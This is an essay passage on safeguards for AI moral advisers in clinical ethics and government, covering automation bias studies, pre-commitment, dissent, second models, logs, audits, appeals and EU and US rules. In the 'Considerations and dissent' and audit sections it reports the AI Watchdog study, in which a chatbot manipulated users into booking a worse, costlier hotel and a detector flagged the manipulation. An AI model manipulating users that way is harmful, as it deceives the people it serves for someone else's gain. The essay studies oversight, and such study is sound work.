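### Why a human decision is not enough

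Many official rules require much less than this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. A signature is enough to satisfy the first kind. The second kind depends on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and Green cites considerable evidence that they can't. London police officers who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system believed them three times as often as they were correct. When American judges departed from the advice of risk scores, they often did so to detain defendants whom the tool would have released.

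Green concludes that these policies can do harm because they make faulty tools look safe and shift the blame to whoever signs off. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Humanwashing* about the phrase "human in the loop", which they compare to green labels on polluting products.

Newer experiments mostly support Green. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Despite their training and their freedom to ignore the advice, doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who got error-free advice.

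Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Some had an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They followed it as often as others followed an AI that ignored both traits. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

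Some evidence points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment. Their notes were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who had not received one, so they probably were not copying the chatbot. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

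Only part of Green's argument applies to moral advice, because hard cases have no established answers to show which overrides were mistakes. But a committee can miss a checkable error, such as advice that treats the wrong relative as the surrogate. Requiring a human to decide guarantees that a named person signs off on the decision, but the four conditions need other measures.

### Limits on the questions

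A hospital can forbid its AI adviser to answer certain questions. This protects patients where a mistake would be irreversible or the law already settles who decides. Stanford Medicine Children's Health takes a similarly cautious approach, Alyx Arnett reports in the trade magazine 24×7. It provides its internal chatbot mainly to non-clinical staff, and wants people to gain experience using such models for administrative work before anyone discusses using them in direct care. No trial seems to have tested whether such limits prevent bad moral decisions.

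Under these safeguards, a doctor alone on a Saturday night loses the help and may instead ask a public chatbot on her phone, where none of the hospital's other safeguards apply. Boston Children's Hospital, which Arnett also describes, gave its staff an internal chatbot as an approved alternative to public ones.

A limit also works only if the software recognises the forbidden questions. The ethicist Larry Churchill argues in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026) that an AI could become much better at ethical reasoning and still fail to notice an ethical issue. A filter that blocks "should we withdraw the ventilator?" might let through "draft a note explaining why further ventilation is futile". It may be easier to limit what staff do with the answer, for instance by forbidding them to cite the adviser as a reason for ending treatment.

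### Recording a view before seeing the advice

If committee members write down a recommendation and their main reason before seeing the advice, the record shows how much the advice changed their views. Deciding first may also reduce the system's influence. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of customer reviews, found that the summaries influenced readers most when they came first. Readers who had already seen the reviews often did not revise their opinion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several *cognitive forcing* measures, which make it harder to accept advice quickly, for example by requiring people to decide before they see it. These measures reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, though they mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

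Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's can lead to worse decisions when the machine is the better judge. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors diagnose difficult cases with a customised GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, that first group did better by about nine points. GPT-4 alone did at least as well as either group, so doctors could lower their scores by sticking to their first answers. In ethics, nobody has shown that the machine is the better judge, which makes an independent human view more valuable.

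In the same trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The chatbot was instructed to analyse the case independently before looking at their answers, but its answers fully overlapped with the doctor's in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Committees could easily make the same mistake, and the result supports giving a system only the facts when asking it for a second opinion. Answering first took the doctors roughly a minute or a minute and a half per case. A committee would need longer, and members who have put a view in writing may become reluctant to give it up.

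### Considerations and dissent

An adviser can set out considerations without giving a verdict, so that its users have no verdict to defer to. The best evidence for this safeguard comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). Clinicians and members of the public read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers varied the men's race and religion at random. When a biased AI recommended what to do, participants chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions were as unbiased as they had been without AI.

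Adding reasons to a verdict seems to work less well than offering considerations without a verdict. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, which is a concern for moral verdicts because they are hard to verify. However, considerations take longer to use than a verdict.

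Mandatory dissent guards against one-sided advice, including one-sided lists of considerations. Whenever the adviser favours an option, it or a committee member must also present the best case against that option. The experiment with military cadets suggests this can work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on an AI when they had to consider why it might be wrong. In that work, users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

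Making users write the objections themselves may not help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made decisions with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example into booking a worse, more expensive hotel. Without any protection, they followed the chatbot 72% of the time. A brief warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed the chatbot 63% of the time, which was not reliably different from having no protection. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a compulsory box on a form could become one more chore for tired staff. An objection from a colleague seems more likely to help.

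Dissent should also be limited to contested cases. If a competent adult refuses surgery, a well-written argument for operating anyway would make an unacceptable option look respectable.

### A second model

A hospital could also ask a second AI system about every case and treat any disagreement as a warning. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. If each is wrong with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), then

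$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09).

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Exactly one wrong | 18% | 9% |
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |

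The second adviser thus avoids 90% of the first one's errors if the two are independent, but only 45% if their errors are correlated. On yes-or-no questions, two independent advisers who agree are wrong about 1% of the time, compared with about 6% for two correlated ones. Correlated advisers also agree more often, so they will reassure people more often even though their agreement is less reliable.

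A randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a version of this safeguard with 72 doctors. All received diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating of three LLMs from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. It also makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers planted the errors and there was no particular reason for other models to make the same ones.

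Real errors are likely to overlap more, since LLMs tend to agree with one another more than with doctors. In ethics, a hospital could measure this overlap only for checkable mistakes, such as a missing consent. Someone also has to deal with every disagreement, between 9% and 18% of cases in this example. Calling an ethicist elsewhere costs more than running a second model, but her mistakes are less likely to match the first model's.

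### Disclosure, logs and audits

Safeguards that operate only within a committee do little for the people its decisions affect. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that research on oversight usually focuses on the person operating the system, although someone else has to live with the decision. *Disclosure* to patients, relatives or the public lets them question advice they would otherwise never hear about. It probably does not make anyone less likely to follow the advice, since knowing that the adviser was a machine made little difference in the experiments on reliance. Doctors and ministers who fear blame may also be tempted to conceal what they asked. A useful disclosure includes the consideration the system raised and why the team accepted it, so that the family can respond to the reasoning.

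*Logs* of every prompt, answer and model version can show when users reword a question until they like the reply. They also help explain why the same question got a different answer in March than in May. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher whom Arnett interviewed, advises hospitals to ask vendors whether the model version can be kept fixed, whether updates are announced, and whether the hospital can test or reverse them. Logging prevents nothing unless somebody reads the logs, and managers may read them to find out who disobeys, as naviHealth's targets show. The logs also contain intimate details about patients, so hospitals have to restrict access.

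*Independent audits* are meant to catch faults that no single ward would notice. Even without an answer key, an auditor can ask each question in reverse, change a patient's race or insurer, remove the stated reason, and check whether the system identifies the lawful decision-maker. These tests should use the system as staff use it, because performance can be worse in use than in earlier tests. In *AI Watchdog*, the program that detected manipulation agreed with the researchers' labels 92% of the time when they selected it, but only about 80% during the experiment.

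Health workers seem to favour regular audits. *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues, 2026) found consistent support for them among 335 American respondents, two thirds of whom had no confidence in existing oversight. But fewer than 2% of the people invited completed the survey, and support for audits is no evidence that they work. In a more informative experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, removing gender and nationality from the AI's inputs reduced gender bias in the final decisions, whereas asking humans to oversee the biased version had not. Removing them did not reduce nationality bias, because people brought their own preferences.

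Green wants the most important check to come before adoption. A government agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. Few institutions could provide that evidence for moral advisers today. The requirement would delay useful systems along with bad ones, and approval could give a system more authority than it deserves.

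### Appeal and protection for those who override

An *appeal* to a human helps when the advice was wrong about a particular person and the staff did not notice. American insurers reversed nearly all the nursing home denials that patients and doctors appealed, but most denials never led to an appeal. Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom do not know about the right or cannot use it. Reviewers may also defer to the same advice. An appeal against ending life support has to suspend the decision, which keeps the patient on a ventilator for longer, and a new committee that has not seen the advice should hear the appeal.

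*Protection for those who override* addresses fear of the consequences, which none of the other measures removes. A hospital could ban targets for agreement with the system and promise not to discipline anyone for overriding it if they record their reasons. It could also require the same short explanation whether people follow or reject the advice, so that rejecting it involves no extra paperwork, and review a random sample of both kinds of decision. Nobody seems to have tested these measures together on moral advice. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed would probably welcome them, since they wanted to know when an override was appropriate.

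Protecting people who override an AI's advice is risky, because some overrides are bad. Green cites evidence that judges were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. A hospital should therefore protect people who give reasons that others can examine, without treating every override as an act of conscience. It cannot protect a doctor from a lawsuit by a patient's family, although a record of careful reasons might help her defence.

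### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring meaningful oversight by law. Providers of *high-risk* systems must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard their outputs or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the providers' duties into practical questions, such as whether overseers can change outputs outside a few predefined exceptions and whether their disagreements lead to improvements in the system.

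The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare services, but not ethics consultation or political advice. A product that recommends ending a particular patient's treatment could still come under the Act as a medical device, if its maker intends it for that purpose and it needs outside approval. A general chatbot that a doctor consults would normally fall outside both categories. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act separately requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but this does not help a son who speaks only to the doctor.

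In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must advise health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, revised in January 2026, relaxes its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but hard ethical cases rarely have only one such option. A tool that only compares values may not be a medical device at all. The exemption requires software to make independent review possible, but it does not ensure that doctors have time to do it.

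The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which process images and other data as well as text, warns that professionals may improperly delegate difficult choices to these models. It recommends independent audits after release for models used on a large scale. The warning describes the problem well, but the guidance is not binding. The American Medical Association's principles call for disclosure and documentation when AI directly affects patient care or medical decisions, which would plausibly cover a chatbot's advice on ventilation. These principles are professional policy, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal.

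The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities' code for ethics consultants covers competence, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A consultant who uses AI still has those duties, but the code does not govern a doctor who asks a chatbot instead of a consultant. The society does not appear to have adopted detailed standards for AI advisers.

Rules for officials mostly concern data protection and decisions about individuals. Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires a human to make the final decision where the likely impact is high, but it covers administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a permit, not a minister's choice of policy. The British government's AI Playbook (2025) asks departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. British departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools, but these records describe the tools,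 not officials' conversations with them. A minister who privately asks a chatbot which groups deserve a vaccine first can therefore comply with all these rules without telling anyone what it advised.

### The safeguards in the two cases

For the ventilated patient, the committee members would first write down their own views. They would then give the system the facts, including both children's memories, without revealing what anyone recommends, and request only considerations and missing information, which might include what the mother had seen at the nursing home. One member would argue against whichever option the committee favoured, and the doctor would tell the children how the committee had used the system. If the committee recommended withdrawal, the son could ask for a fresh review before anyone acted on it.

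These measures should prevent the hospital from adopting the system's recommendation without noticing, and they give the son a person with whom he can dispute the decision. They cannot establish what his mother meant. A second model would add little, because it would have the same sparse description of her, and an audit would only show how the system usually behaves. If the doctor has to decide within the hour, most of the procedure is impossible, and she should continue treatment where that keeps both options open, unless the patient has validly refused it.

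The minister has a week, so her officials can use most of the safeguards, but their relative importance is different in her case. The useful limit is to bar the chatbot from the moral weighting, here the choice between counting deaths and counting years of life. Officials would ask the chatbot for the strongest case for the order she is inclined to reject. They would also log every prompt and publish the full set with the decision, so that she could not quote only the answer that suited her. Publication might discourage officials from exploring unpopular options, which is a reason to wait until she has decided.

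An individual appeal is a poor remedy here, because it can move one bus driver up the queue but leaves the order of priority unchanged for everyone else. Parliament has to correct the order itself, and it can do so only if the minister states how much weight she gave to age, poverty and risk. An official who warned her against the order the chatbot recommended would also need protection, perhaps through a right to have the objection recorded in the advice she receives.

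### Whether the savings survive

Hospitals and ministries want AI advisers partly because they are quick and cheap, but nearly every safeguard takes up somebody's time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human approval of every decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve. If full safeguards take as long as an ordinary consultation, a hospital has little reason to use an AI adviser instead.

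The objection is stronger for some hospitals than for others. If the safeguards take three people an extra hour and a half each per case, an American ethics service with the median three cases a year would spend 13.5 hours a year on them, which is far cheaper than hiring an ethicist. The busiest service, with 750 cases, would spend 3,375 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. But a hospital with that many cases presumably has trained ethicists already, and could use AI mainly for records and drafts, which the ethicists can check against the originals.

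A hospital can also match the safeguards to the stakes, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. Staff might review samples of routine uses, such as finding a policy, and keep the full procedure for cases where the advice could affect whether someone lives or where the patient cannot speak for herself. Hospitals that use the same system could share the cost of audits and version testing, because one audit serves them all.

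A hospital that expected to save money by replacing its ethicist with a software subscription would still lose some of those savings, because it would need people with the time and competence to disagree with the software. It could keep the full savings only by giving up that oversight, which would leave nobody in a position to reject the software's advice.
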